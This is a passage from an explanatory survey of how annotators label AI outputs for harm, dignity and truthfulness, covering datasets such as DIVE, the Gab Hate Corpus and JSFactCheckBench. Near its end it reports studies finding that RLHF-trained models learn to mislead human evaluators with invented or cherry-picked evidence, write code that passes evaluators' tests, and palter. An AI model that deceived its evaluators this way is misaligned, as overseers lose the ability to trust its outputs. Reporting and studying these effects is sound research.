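Rastogi and colleagues compared groups by estimating the probability that a rating from one group is higher than a rating from another, holding the other demographic traits and the topic constant. A probability of 0.5 means no difference.

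| Comparison | Harm to self | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Women rate higher than men | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Black annotators rate higher than White annotators | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Ages 18–27 rate higher than ages 44 and over | 0.503 | 0.502 |

All of these differences are statistically significant, but with 32,000 responses even a negligible difference can be. The difference for age is negligible, and the others are modest. An annotator's gender is a very weak predictor of how that person will rate an image.

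Modest differences between groups of annotators can still change whether an image is labelled unsafe. Rastogi and colleagues simulated an ordinary safety evaluation by repeatedly drawing five ratings from one group and five from everybody else, and labelling an image unsafe if its average rating exceeded a threshold. Of the 450 pairs in the bias category, the South Asian, Latinx and Black groups each flagged 24 to 28 (about 6%) that the remaining annotators would probably have labelled safe.

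The group differences shrink when annotators rate harm to other people. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Just a strange pic*, analysed the same annotators' answers more closely and found that 79% gave higher average ratings for harm to others than for harm to themselves. On a scale from 0 to 4, White annotators' average rose from 0.70 for themselves to 1.04 for others, while Black annotators' average rose from 1.09 to 1.23. Wang, Díaz and colleagues write that annotators were more consistent about harm to themselves, but their reported agreement scores of 0.568 for self and 0.658 for others suggest the opposite. Higher agreement about harm to others would also fit the narrower gaps between groups, since people who guess at the public's reaction may be guessing at roughly the same thing.

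When a form asks about harm to "others" without defining the word, annotators may have different people in mind. A White annotator might think of Black viewers and a Black annotator of the general public, and both would have answered the question as written. A project that wants annotators to predict harm to other people should name those people, such as "teenagers who use this app". If it can recruit them, it is better to ask them about harm to themselves, so nobody has to guess.

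Some groups' greater sensitivity in this data doesn't come mainly from seeing themselves depicted. Many of the images sexualised women, so Wang, Díaz and colleagues tested whether this explained women's higher ratings by removing the 350 sexual or gender-related pairs. The contrast between men and women in the step from self to others barely changed (from 0.155 to 0.140), and women's ratings still differed significantly from men's. Removing 200 pairs about race and nationality changed the contrast between White and non-White annotators just as little. Individual items can reverse the average pattern. For one pair involving a racial slur, every Black annotator rated the image safe and every other annotator rated it unsafe, though DIVE collected about one rating per group, so there were probably around six Black annotators.

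### The gap from trained raters

The raters trained in the safety policy flagged 24% of DIVE's pairs as unsafe by majority vote. Rastogi and colleagues compared these verdicts with those of the 637 annotators and found that the trained raters missed many cases of bias but fewer of explicit or violent imagery. Two automatic safety classifiers also missed many bias cases. Rastogi and colleagues conclude that current evaluations may miss harms that a diverse group of annotators is better at catching.

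The conclusion is plausible, but DIVE exaggerates the gap. A majority of the five trained raters means at least three "unsafe" votes, or at least four with the submitter's. In the table above, 241 pairs in DIVE have at least four, which gives the 24%. The same rule gives 53% in the whole of Adversarial Nibbler. The trained raters seem lenient in DIVE largely because the selection gave the lowest priority to pairs they had all rated unsafe. The crowd's scores are also skewed towards harm, because Rastogi and colleagues took the higher of each annotator's two ratings before finding the most common score. The comparison is better evidence of where the policy and the public disagree, which is mostly over bias, than of how often they disagree.

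Rastogi and colleagues had no demographic information about the trained raters, so they could not tell whether the two groups disagreed because of the training or because of the raters' own backgrounds. The two groups were also answering different questions, in the sense described in the previous section. A trained rater who passes a stereotyped picture that the policy allows has made no mistake, and if the public objects to the picture, the policy may need to change.

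### What the comments reveal

*Just a strange pic* is mainly about the 5,372 comments that DIVE's annotators left. A third of the annotators wrote none, and the 90 most prolific wrote at least a third of the comments. The comments therefore don't reliably show how common a thought was, but they are good evidence of how people chose their ratings.

The task was to rate the image, but many annotators let the prompt affect their rating. One wrote, "The image isn't harmful but the prompt definitely is. Yikes". Sometimes the prompt made an image seem less harmful. For the prompt "Red paint over man sleeping", 28 annotators ticked violence and four ticked "not harmful", and several explained that people who had not read the prompt would take the paint for blood. Whether that image is harmful depends on whether the annotator imagines it being seen by the user who typed the prompt or by a stranger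 who comes across it later, and the form did not specify which.

Image quality also influenced the harm ratings, though the designers had not asked about it. Text-to-image models often produced mangled faces and misplaced limbs. Some annotators treated these as technical faults, and others found them disturbing or read them as signs of pain. Annotators can give a distorted face and a violent scene the same 3 on the harm scale, even though an engineer would want to fix them in quite different ways. Wang, Díaz and colleagues suggest asking about distortion separately.

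The fixed list of reasons (violence, sex, stereotypes, other) also left out much of what annotators felt. Fear was the emotion they mentioned most, 233 times. Nearly half of those mentions concerned violent images, but the next largest share concerned images that annotators had marked as not harmful. Evidently, many people can be frightened by an image without thinking it harmful. Nudity tended to displace other concerns, perhaps because it is easier to identify than a stereotype. Wang, Díaz and colleagues propose letting annotators name a primary and a secondary concern, so that a sexualised picture of a secretary can be labelled under both sex and stereotypes.

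They also used the language model GPT-4o to tag moral themes in the comments, and reported that concerns about care, equality and purity were associated with higher harm ratings. This finding deserves little weight because GPT-4o's tags often didn't match those of trained people on posts they had already tagged. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was between 0.24 and 0.54, where 1 is perfect.

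### Checking labels without an answer key

No outside fact determines how harmful the picture of the secretary is, so the easiest thing to check is whether annotators were paying attention. Rastogi and colleagues mixed in five harmless pairs, such as a photo of an Irish dog, and expected everyone to mark them "not at all harmful". They also flagged annotators who finished too quickly, wrote almost nothing, contradicted themselves or chose "not harmful" very often. The last criterion would catch a sincerely tolerant person as easily as a careless one, so it was important that somebody read each flagged annotator's answers before discarding them.

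These checks say nothing about the contested items. For those, Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues propose testing whether an annotator's or a group's scores carry information about somebody else's verdicts. Let *S* be the score from 0 to 4, and let *U* be 1 when the reference counts the item as unsafe. If higher scores mean more serious harm, then

$$P(U=1 \mid S=0) \le P(U=1 \mid S=1) \le \dots \le P(U=1 \mid S=4)$$

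One measure is whether the share of unsafe items rises with the score a group gives, so that items scored 3 include a larger share of unsafe ones than items scored 2. A second measure is in effect the chance that an unsafe item gets a higher score than a safe one. A group can do well on the second measure and badly on the first if it separates serious cases from trivial ones but its middle scores don't rise with the share of unsafe items.

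Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues tried this on DIVE with two references. Against the trained raters' policy-based verdicts, Latinx and East Asian annotators did worst at ordering the items, though they separated unsafe from safe about as well as others did. Against the pooled judgement of all the other annotators, Black annotators did worst on both measures. Black annotators had not stood out against the policy-based verdicts, possibly, the researchers suggest, because the policy's guidelines deliberately cover harms to marginalised groups. Because the same ratings can look sound or unsound depending on the reference, the method is useful for finding items where a group sees something that others don't, but dangerous as a filter for bad annotators. The researchers warn against using it to exclude groups.

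A project should consider whether it asked a bad question before blaming annotators for odd data. DIVE asked annotators how "harmful or offensive" an image was, and offered "it is not harmful" among the reasons for their rating. An annotator who found a picture offensive but harmless could reasonably give it a 3 and tick "not harmful", and would look inconsistent. If many annotators contradict themselves in the same way, the wording is more likely to be at fault than the annotators.

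Ratings clustered at 0 and 4, with few in between, can also be a sign of an unclear question, because some annotators may be judging the prompt and others the image. A small pilot can test this by randomly assigning half of the annotators the original question and the other half a version that specifies what to judge and whose harm to consider. If the ratings form a single cluster under the new wording, the original question caused the split. If they still form two clusters, the annotators probably disagree about the harm.

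## Labelling dignity

Suppose the user now mentions that the neighbours with the barking dog are immigrants, and the chatbot replies that people from their country have never known how to treat animals. Call this reply C. It ranks a whole nationality below other people, and the developer may well want to know that. But an annotator asked who the reply could hurt might reasonably tick "nobody", because it gives no instructions that someone could be hurt by following, the neighbours will never see it, and the user may even like it.

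Dignity here means a person's standing as somebody of equal worth. A text attacks it by presenting people as lesser because of the group they belong to. Harm depends on consequences and offence on feelings, but an attack on dignity depends on what the text states or implies about people. A reply that swears and calls drugging a dog idiotic may offend the user without treating anyone as inferior. *DisaBench* describes a failure in which a chatbot answers a deaf user's question about careers with a list of jobs that deaf people can have. The list is polite and injures nobody, but it implies that deafness determines what the user can do.

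A project therefore can't measure dignity by asking annotators how upset they are. People who share the contempt in reply C won't be upset by it, and people who have heard it often may no longer be.

### Questions an annotator can answer

The question "Does this text attack human dignity?" is too abstract to put to annotators, and experts struggle to make it concrete. *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) compared three specifications of "hate-based rhetoric", two drafted by AI systems and one adapted by the researchers from an existing academic definition. An expert on hateful content spent about 15 hours on the evaluation and gave all three 1 out of 5 for clarity. This is one person's rating, and the adaptation may have lost something from the original, but there is no reason to expect a crowd worker to do better with a single sentence.

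*Annotating for Hate Speech* (2020) describes a scheme that replaces the yes/no label with a series of smaller questions, such as whether a post makes a suggestion and, if so, whether the suggestion calls for violence. It deliberately avoids asking how intense the hatred is, because people's impressions of intensity vary so much. A form for chatbot replies could work in the same way:

> Read the whole conversation, but judge only the last reply.
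> 1. Does the reply refer to a group of people, or to somebody as a member of a group? If not, skip to question 5.
> 2. Does it state or imply that members of this group are worth less than other people (for example, that they are less intelligent, less moral, less human or entitled to fewer rights)?
> 3. If so, does the reply endorse that view, report it or argue against it?
> 4. Does the reply call for violence against the group, or approve of it?
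> 5. Did you personally find the reply offensive?

Because of question 3, a reply that quotes a racist claim to rebut it does not get the same label as the claim itself. Question 5 lets annotators record their dislike of swearing separately, so it is less likely to affect their answers to question 2. Reply C is easy to label, but a reply that tells a wheelchair user how brave they are to go shopping is harder, because some annotators will see a compliment and others will see the assumption that a disabled person's ordinary life is pitiable.

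### The Gab Hate Corpus

The best-known dataset built around dignity comes from Gab, a social network that has welcomed extremists. In *Introducing the Gab Hate Corpus*, Kennedy, Atari and colleagues (2022) collected 27,665 posts and had at least three people label each one. They based their labels on legal precedent, earlier coding schemes, and definitions from psychology and sociology. Separate labels mark an "assault on human dignity" and a call for violence. Others record which group the post targets and how it is phrased.

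The short definition behind the corpus covers "language that intends to attack the dignity of a group of people", by inciting either violence or hatred. An insult counts only if it casts a group as lesser, so calling a nationality stupid qualifies but calling a senator an idiot doesn't. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) summarises the definition more loosely, to include language that "derogates" or that supports a hateful ideology. An annotator working from the looser version would presumably flag more posts. The word "intends" is also awkward to reuse in AI safety, because annotators would have to guess a chatbot's intentions, and it is simpler to ask them what its reply implies.

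Separate labels for dignity and violence are sensible, because a post can compare people to vermin without proposing to harm them. Later researchers have often merged the two into a single "hate speech" label. *Corpus Considerations for Annotator Modeling and Scaling* (2024) gives a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25 for this merged label and classes the corpus as prescriptive. Chance-corrected coefficients tend to be low when one answer is rare, and hateful posts are probably a minority in this corpus, which is meant to be representative of Gab. Even so, 0.25 is poor for trained annotators applying a written standard. A project also can't use the merged figure to decide whether to rewrite its rule on dignity or its rule on violence.

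The annotators were 18 psychology undergraduates working as research assistants. They read a coding manual and then had to pass a test of about thirty messages. Most were young, educated and liberal, so they may have shared assumptions that neither the manual nor the test would reveal.

### How stereotypes enter the labels

A dignity label records whether a text demeans a group, and annotators may look down on some groups themselves. Davani, Atari and colleagues (2023) examined this problem in three studies, from individual annotators to trained classifiers, in *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes*.

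In the first study, 857 American adults rated a typical member of eight groups, including immigrants, Muslims, women and liberals. Ratings of friendliness, helpfulness and peacefulness gave a score for warmth, and a rating of intelligence gave a score for competence. The participants then applied the short dignity definition to 56 Gab posts, seven about each group, on which the original annotators had been sharply divided. People who rated a group as more competent found more hate speech against it. Each extra point of competence on the eight-point scale was associated with 3% more hate labels and 25% lower odds of disagreeing with other annotators. Warmth made no significant difference.

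An effect of 3% per point is small, adding up to about 23% between the bottom and the top of the scale. For somebody who flags three of the seven posts, that is less than one extra post. The study is also correlational, but the direction of the effect is worrying for dignity in particular, because it suggests that people who think little of a group are less likely to notice when a text demeans it. Röttger and colleagues found that annotators given a short definition tend to fall back on their own views, so the short definition used here may have made this worse.

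In their second study, Davani and colleagues analysed the labels of the 18 trained annotators. They had no stereotype ratings from these people, so they measured how closely each group's name was associated with words for competence and warmth in text from Wikipedia. The trained annotators disagreed more about posts that mentioned groups stereotyped as cold or incompetent. Unlike in the first study, posts about supposedly less competent groups were more likely to get a hate label. The study can't distinguish between two possible explanations. The training may have made the annotators alert to attacks on marginalised groups, or Gab's users may attack those groups more often, in which case the labels show no bias.

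The third study trained three kinds of classifier on the majority labels, 100 times each, and checked their errors on posts held back from training. All three wrongly flagged harmless posts more often when the posts mentioned groups stereotyped as cold or incompetent. The one based on the language model BERT flagged every harmless post that mentioned "bisexual" but hardly any that mentioned "Buddhist". The hate speech that the classifiers missed followed no consistent pattern. Davani and colleagues counted an error whenever a classifier contradicted the majority vote. The annotators had disagreed most about these same groups, so some of the errors are probably contested posts. Still, a filter with this fault would block a bisexual user's ordinary questions, even though the labels were meant to protect people's dignity.

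### Separate questions and a single scale

*The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) describes a dataset that splits the judgement of hate speech into ten questions. The dataset contains 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit, labelled by 11,143 American crowd workers. Annotators first identified the group that a comment was about. They then answered separate questions about whether the comment was respectful, insulting or humiliating, whether it stated that the group was inferior or superior, and whether it dehumanised the group, for instance by comparing its members to an animal. Further questions covered violence and genocide. Most questions had five possible answers.

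Agreement was low, with an alpha below 0.5 on every question. The most direct question about dignity, whether a comment presents the group as inferior, had markedly lower agreement than most of the others. But when Sachdeva and colleagues reduced the five answer options to two, agreement rose considerably on inferiority, dehumanisation and violence. Annotators seem to agree more on whether a comment dehumanises people than on how strongly it does so. A yes-or-no question is therefore probably enough for a project that asks about dehumanisation.

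The questions also measured partly different things. Answers about violence and genocide correlated strongly with each other but only weakly with answers to the other questions, as one would expect if many comments degrade people without threatening them.

The ten answers from each annotator feed into a Rasch model, a statistical method that originated in educational testing. In a test, it estimates the ability of the pupils and the difficulty of the questions together. Here it estimates where each comment lies on a scale from supportive to genocidal, and how readily each annotator sees hatefulness. For neighbouring answers *k* − 1 and *k*, such as "agree" and "strongly agree",

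$$\log \frac{p_k}{p_{k-1}} = \theta - \delta - \alpha - \tau_k$$

The comment's position is *θ*, and the question's difficulty is *δ*. The question about genocide has a high *δ* because only extreme comments get a "yes". The term *τ* allows for some answers being rarer than others. The annotator's threshold is *α*. Sachdeva and colleagues call it "severity", which is confusing because annotators with a higher *α* label fewer comments as hateful.

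With only two answers and *τ* set to 0, the probability of a "yes" is

$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \delta - \alpha)}}$$

This is the same curve that reward models use, with a term added for the annotator. Suppose the question is whether a comment dehumanises a group, and *δ* is 0.5. Comment X has a position of 0 and comment Y, which is worse, has a position of 1. The model then predicts these shares of "yes" answers:

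| | Annotators with a low threshold (*α* = −1) | Annotators with a high threshold (*α* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Comment X (*θ* = 0) | 62% | 18% |
| Comment Y (*θ* = 1) | 82% | 38% |

If X, the milder comment, happens to go to annotators with a low threshold and Y to annotators with a high one, X gets 62% of the votes and Y gets 38%, so X looks worse. The Rasch model can put them in the right order if it can compare the annotators with each other. To allow this, each annotator's 26 comments included six from a shared reference set, and the other 20 overlapped with those given to other annotators.

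Chris Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues, who designed the method, conclude in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) that annotators don't need to agree. (Brendan Kennedy, who led the work on Gab, is a different researcher.) Two people with very different thresholds should give different answers to the same comment. Each annotator does need to be consistent, so the team removed those whose answers were too erratic or too uniform for the model, along with those who rushed or missed obvious targets. That left 8,472 annotators and 39,565 comments.

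The model's weakness is that it gives each annotator a single threshold for everything. In a companion study of the same data, Sachdeva and colleagues report that annotators were more likely to see hateful elements in speech about their own groups. Someone with a low threshold for comments about Muslims and a high one for comments about women doesn't fit the model, and may look erratic despite being well informed about one of the subjects. Correcting for thresholds also amounts to estimating what a typical annotator in the pool would say, and over 80% of this pool identified as White.

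### Who has standing to judge

There are two reasons to prefer in-group annotators, meaning people who belong to the group that a text is about. They may know things that others don't, such as whether a slur has become a friendly word among the people it once targeted. They may also have a claim to decide, because it is their standing that is at issue. Data can test the first reason but not the second. (Whether an annotator's background affects labels in general is a broader question, which belongs with the choice of annotators.)

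*ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) collected about 40,000 labels on 6,822 posts about eight groups, including Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQ+ people. Three annotators from the group and three from outside it rated how toxic each post would be to the group on a scale from 1 to 5, and the researchers treated scores above 3 as toxic. A language model wrote the posts for an earlier dataset, and 4,302 of them come with an invented conversation around them. When annotators saw the conversation, they rated posts about Muslims, women and Black people as toxic more often, and posts about the other groups less often.

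In-group and other annotators disagreed on 27.5% of the posts, but much of this is likely to be ordinary disagreement between small panels rather than a difference between communities. Alpha was only 0.30 to 0.47 in this data. With 40% of posts toxic and agreement at that level, a rough calculation suggests that two panels of three people from the same population would reach different majority verdicts on more than a fifth of posts.

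The direction of the differences is better evidence. Outsiders more often saw toxicity that the in-group did not, especially in posts about women, LGBTQ+ people and Jewish people. But for posts about Asian people, outsiders tended to miss toxicity that the in-group saw. Outsiders had to guess how other people would react, and most of DIVE's annotators also gave higher ratings when they had to guess at harm to others. So the fear that outsiders will overlook attacks on a group is justified for only some groups.

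Suvarna and colleagues also trained the same language model on different sets of labels and tested it against in-group labels:

| Labels used for training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 64.3% |
| Outsiders only | 72.3% |
| Both, by majority vote | 74.9% |
| In-group only | 75.2% |

They conclude that in-group labels are the better signal and recommend them as the gold standard. But on a test set of 669 posts, the gap between 74.9% and 75.2% is two posts, even though the test used the in-group's own labels as the answer key. Leaving out the in-group lowered accuracy by about 3 points, while leaving out the outsiders barely raised it. On accuracy alone, this supports including in-group annotators but gives little reason to exclude everyone else. A developer who thinks the group has a right to decide will want in-group labels regardless.

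### Replacing the crowd with expertise

*DisaBench* goes further and uses no general crowd. Researchers at Microsoft held five workshops with more than 100 disabled people before settling on twelve categories of harm. Several of these, such as pity, dehumanisation and erasure, concern dignity more than injury. Disabled contributors could veto any category they didn't recognise as meaningful. Annotators with experience of disability, including the researchers, then judged 525 chatbot replies, with two people judging each reply.

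The annotators disagreed on 143 replies. Agreement was highest on physical harm and stereotyping, and close to chance on pity (kappa 0.09) and erasure (0.18). The paper argues that vague guidelines can't be the cause because the same guidelines produced agreement elsewhere, but guidelines can be clear about physical harm and unclear about pity. The figures for pity and erasure also rest on only about 30 replies each. Still, disabled people do hold different views about what is patronising, so differences in values are a plausible explanation for the low agreement.

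A fifth person settled the disputes, marking 57 replies harmful and 86 safe. This person was an expert in attacking AI systems to expose their faults but had no lived experience of disability. The authors report that the adjudicator flagged fewer subtle harms than annotators whose experience matched the category. The only judge without the expertise that the project was built on therefore decided the most contested questions about disabled people's dignity. No group of non-disabled annotators labelled the same replies, so the study can't show how much lived experience adds. Two automatic classifiers caught only 1 to 2% of the replies that annotators had labelled harmful.

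Lawyers offer a different kind of expertise. Human rights law starts from the idea that people have rights simply because they are human, and its treaties don't depend on what any group of annotators prefers. In *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs*, Thais, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) used this law to write test scenarios about the right to water. The scenarios test legal reasoning, such as which obligation a government has breached. They don't involve labelling demeaning text, but the project shows what working with experts involves. The team required at least two years of relevant study or practice. Ten of 17 applicants qualified, and the team found six more experts through personal contacts. The experts were unpaid, many dropped out, and three scenarios received no ratings.

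An agreed body of law did not guarantee agreed judgements either. Two annotators scored 40 answers in which language models proposed remedies for a violation. When the researchers reduced the scores to right or wrong, kappa was 0.02, which is no better than chance. But the original five-point scores correlated at 0.42, so the annotators ranked the answers somewhat alike. One may simply have been stricter, a difference that a Rasch model can estimate if annotators score enough of the same items.

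### When members of a group disagree

The obvious objection to in-group annotation is that members of a group disagree with one another. Suvarna and colleagues concede that a group's average score hides the range of opinion within it and overlooks people who belong to several groups. In their data, three women represent all women, and a majority vote hides any disagreement among them.

One reply is that annotators don't have to agree to be worth consulting. Three people who know how a slur is used are better informed than three who don't, even if they split two to one on a particular post. That is a good argument for recruiting them, but it doesn't justify treating the majority's label as the whole group's view.

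Another reply is to involve more people earlier, as *DisaBench* did. A hundred people can't label every item, but they can say which categories of insult matter to them, and they may agree that pity is demeaning even if they disagree about whether a given sentence is pitying. But the people consulted may not be representative either. The workshop participants came through a disability employee network, so presumably most of them had jobs, and many disabled people do not.

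The most useful response is to treat disagreement within the group as a result. *DisaBench* calls for future work to separate outputs that a model should never produce from those that depend on preference and context. In-group labels can help sort them if a project keeps each person's label and collects more than three per item. If nine out of ten immigrants from the neighbours' country find reply C demeaning, the developer has good grounds for a rule against it. But if disabled annotators split evenly over "how brave of you to go shopping", the developer has no group verdict to enforce, and the chatbot might do better to answer the question about the shops without mentioning bravery.

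## Labelling truthfulness

Most of the work in labelling truthfulness is finding evidence, because many questions of truth have answers that don't depend on the annotator. Two annotators may never agree on whether reply A is harmful, but if they disagree about whether the antihistamine it mentions makes dogs drowsy, they can look it up. If annotators vote without checking, the result shows only what they believe.

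A single true-or-false label rarely fits a whole reply, because most replies make several claims. Suppose reply A states that the drug makes dogs drowsy, that pharmacies sell it without a prescription, and that a vet should set the dose. A veterinary handbook can settle the first claim. Whether the second is true may depend on the country and change over time. The third is advice, so no evidence could make it true or false. An annotator giving the whole reply one label would have to weigh these claims against each other, and the label would not show which claim was wrong. Projects therefore split a reply into claims, look for evidence on each one, and judge the claim against that evidence.

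### How one project checked 1,913 claims

*Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada et al., 2026) describes JSFactCheckBench, a Japanese dataset for testing how well language models check facts. The team started from 85 questions about misleading information that had circulated on Japanese social media, such as whether calling an ambulance costs money. Language models wrote two answers to each question. Another model split the answers into statements and made each one understandable on its own, for instance by replacing pronouns with names. After the team removed duplicates and unintelligible statements, 1,913 remained, about 11 per answer.

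The team then ran a web search for each claim and kept up to ten pages from a list of approved sites. Three professional annotators read the question, the whole answer and the pages, and labelled the claim. The final labels were:

| Label | Meaning | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | The evidence shows that the claim is correct | 48.6% |
| Refuted | The evidence shows that the claim is wrong | 13.1% |
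| NotEnoughInfo | The claim states a fact, but the pages don't settle it | 29.2% |
| Unevaluable | No evidence could settle the claim, for example because it is a recommendation | 9.1% |

Annotators also recorded the page and passage they relied on. Each label holds for a stated date, because the answers to 46% of the questions can change, for example when a company changes its policy.

When annotators disagreed, a verdict of "Supported" or "Refuted" overrode "NotEnoughInfo", even if only one annotator had reached a verdict. Departing from majority vote makes sense here because one annotator may find evidence, such as the tax office's announcement, that the other two miss. Majority vote applied only when annotators were split between "Supported" and "Refuted", and "Unevaluable" counted only if all three annotators chose it. These rules resolved 98% of the factuality labels automatically,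 and two more annotators discussed the rest.

The 98% measures how often the rules produced a label, not how often the annotators agreed. A rule that lets one annotator outrank two will resolve most disagreements, however many there are. It also lets one annotator who misreads a passage overrule two who noticed that it neither supports nor refutes the claim. This is riskier for negative claims, such as that the weather agency has *not* announced something, because the guidelines had annotators mark these "Supported" if none of the pages mentioned an announcement. One "Supported" vote could presumably outrank two "NotEnoughInfo" votes even if no passage backed it.

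Three annotations cost about $7.50 per claim and took nine minutes, so checking one answer with 11 claims costs more than $80. To validate the labels, two more annotators relabelled 50 claims, and all three sets of labels agreed on 94% of them. But the relabellers received the passages that the original annotators had found, so the check tests whether people read a passage the same way, not whether they would have found the right one. The original annotators had instructions to go through the pages in order and stop once they could decide. If someone stopped at a page that supported a claim before reaching a better page that refuted it, the relabellers would have confirmed the mistake.

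Finding the evidence is probably harder than judging it. Niwa and colleagues gave six language models the same claims with different amounts of help. The models' average F1 scores ranged from 0.69 to 0.77 when they saw only the deciding passage, and from 0.46 to 0.71 when they had to find the evidence among up to ten pages. People may do better, and a project can check by having a second team search from scratch for evidence on 50 claims, which would cost $375 at $7.50 per claim.

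*Truth in Contrast* (Srey, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to such a test. Two of the researchers, with access to the web, labelled claims from biographies written by a language model. They agreed on 88.1% of 109 English claims (kappa 0.73). Disagreement arising from the search may help explain why this is lower than the 94% in the Japanese check, but the claims were also different. The two researchers agreed on all 71 claims translated from Hindi biographies. The kappa for the English claims is still far higher than in most of the projects on harm and dignity.

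### Where perspective still enters

Labelling truthfulness requires deciding which claims matter. Niwa and colleagues had annotators mark whether each claim answers the question directly, gives related information or is irrelevant. Only a quarter of the claims were direct answers. If every claim counts equally, an answer with the false claim that people must pay for ambulances can still score well by giving the right emergency number. Overall scores for fact-checking models can also hide errors on direct answers. In one comparison of six models, Anthropic's Sonnet 5 had the highest overall accuracy but was the least accurate of the four best models on direct answers.

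Sometimes, though, the claim that matters most for safety is not the direct answer. If reply A wrongly mentioned in passing that the drug is safe with any other medicine, this scheme would class the mistake as related information, even though acting on it could kill the dog. People running a safety project should consider what would happen if somebody believed the claim.

The choice of sources can determine the verdict on a disputed question before annotators see it. The Japanese list has 1,397 web domains, including those of government bodies, companies, newspapers and sites that Wikipedia often cites. It excludes blogs and two fact-checking sites that might have given away the verdict. All annotators saw the same pages, and outsiders can inspect the list. Preferring institutions that are accountable for what they publish is a defensible decision about whom to trust, but readers may decide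 differently. Twelve of the 85 questions concern nuclear energy, and annotators relied on national government sites more than any other kind. A reader who distrusts the government on radiation has little reason to accept a verdict based on a ministry's web page.

The "NotEnoughInfo" label also depends on the choice of sources, because it describes the search as much as the claim. Annotators nearly always had pages to read, but the team had excluded PDF files, and official reports are often published as PDFs. With different sources, some of these claims would have been labelled "Supported" or "Refuted".

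Annotators can also disagree about whether a statement is factual. Under the guidelines, the claim that Japan spends "a large budget" on scholarships is unevaluable because it gives no figure or standard of comparison. An annotator who considers the budget obviously large might find a page with the amount and choose "Supported". The claim would then be labelled "Supported" even if the other two annotators had correctly chosen "Unevaluable".

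### What happens when annotators don't look things up

Annotators who compare chatbot replies often have a few minutes and no evidence, so they go by how a reply sounds. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested this by secretly instructing models to answer either cautiously or with authority. Crowd workers marked factual errors in the replies, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves. The crowd workers missed errors in general, and missed more when a reply was assertive. They also marked more errors in cautious replies than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer, probably because cautious replies were shorter and claimed less. The researchers concede that their own labels were not strictly unbiased.

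Asking directly about facts did not fully solve the problem. In another test, Hosking and colleagues gave annotators replies to a different question. These replies were off topic but no less accurate, and the instructions told annotators to judge facts regardless of the request. Annotators still marked more factual errors in them, apparently because a bad overall impression affected every answer on the form. Annotators also agreed less on factual errors than on any other error type, at 0.64 compared with 0.94 for refusals.

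A separate group rated the overall quality of the replies. Refusing to answer lowered these ratings most, and factual errors lowered them much less. A reward model trained on overall ratings will therefore learn to penalise refusals much more than factual errors.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, examined what happens next, when developers train a model to win approval. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the training with a reward model described at the start.) They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. People then had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program. Training barely improved correctness, but people approved wrong outputs much more often:

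| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, human judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences between chatbots | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models invented or cherry-picked evidence more convincingly and argued for wrong answers without contradicting themselves. Their programs were harder to read but passed the tests that evaluators wrote. The evaluators used the full three minutes on the questions and wrote slightly more tests for the trained model's programs, so laziness doesn't explain their mistakes. When Wen and colleagues trained models with the correct answers as the reward, the wrong outputs misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem. The models were small, and three minutes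 is very little time to check a passage of several thousand words, though many annotators of chatbot replies work under similar pressure.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of replies with a perfect satisfaction rating to over 80%. On the Marketplace benchmark, RLHF also increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). Paltering is especially hard to catch with claim-level labels, because every claim in such a reply can be "Supported".

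Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, secretly swapped participants' choices between texts, and 91% of the swaps went unnoticed. This suggests that people may not remember what they preferred. People who had checked the texts closely would presumably have noticed more often, though the result doesn't show that the original choices were wrong.

More time alone probably won't fix this if annotators still have nothing to check a reply against. A form for truthfulness should give them evidence and make them use it:

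> Judge one claim at a time, using only the pages listed below it.
> 1. Could evidence settle this claim? If it is advice or an opinion, choose "cannot be checked" and go to the next claim.
> 2. Do the pages show that the claim was true on the date above, show that it was false, or leave it open?
> 3. Paste the sentence you relied on. If you left the claim open, say whether the pages were irrelevant or contradicted each other.
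> 4. If the claim were false and somebody believed it, how bad could the result be?
>
> After judging the last claim, say whether somebody who believed the whole reply would come away with a false impression.

The last question is meant to catch paltering. Annotators must answer it from their own judgement, so a project should expect more disagreement on it than on the others.

### Truth and political disagreement

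Evidence persuades people less when they distrust its source. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey in which about 70% of US Republicans expected fact-checkers to favour one side. Ordinary people from both sides could judge claims instead, but research on such crowds is mixed. In one study reviewed there, small, politically balanced groups of crowd workers predicted fairly well what most fact-checkers would conclude about a headline. Other studies found that conservative or highly polarised workers were less accurate, or that even well-informed crowds did worse than professionals. The headline study measured success by agreement with fact-checkers, so it won't reassure anyone who thinks the fact-checkers are biased.

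Training on apparently uncontroversial facts can have political effects too. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models of three sizes on four datasets of true and false statements, such as science questions and everyday facts. They then had the models score 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics. In 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and size, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average. This preference was strong on labour unions, but right-leaning statements scored higher on taxes and the death penalty.

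The datasets contained very little political material, and Fulay and colleagues removed what they found before training. They also trained a basic model that uses only short sequences of words, to test whether true statements and left-leaning ones share a style. Style seemed to explain the result for one dataset but not for the other three, so the cause remains unknown.

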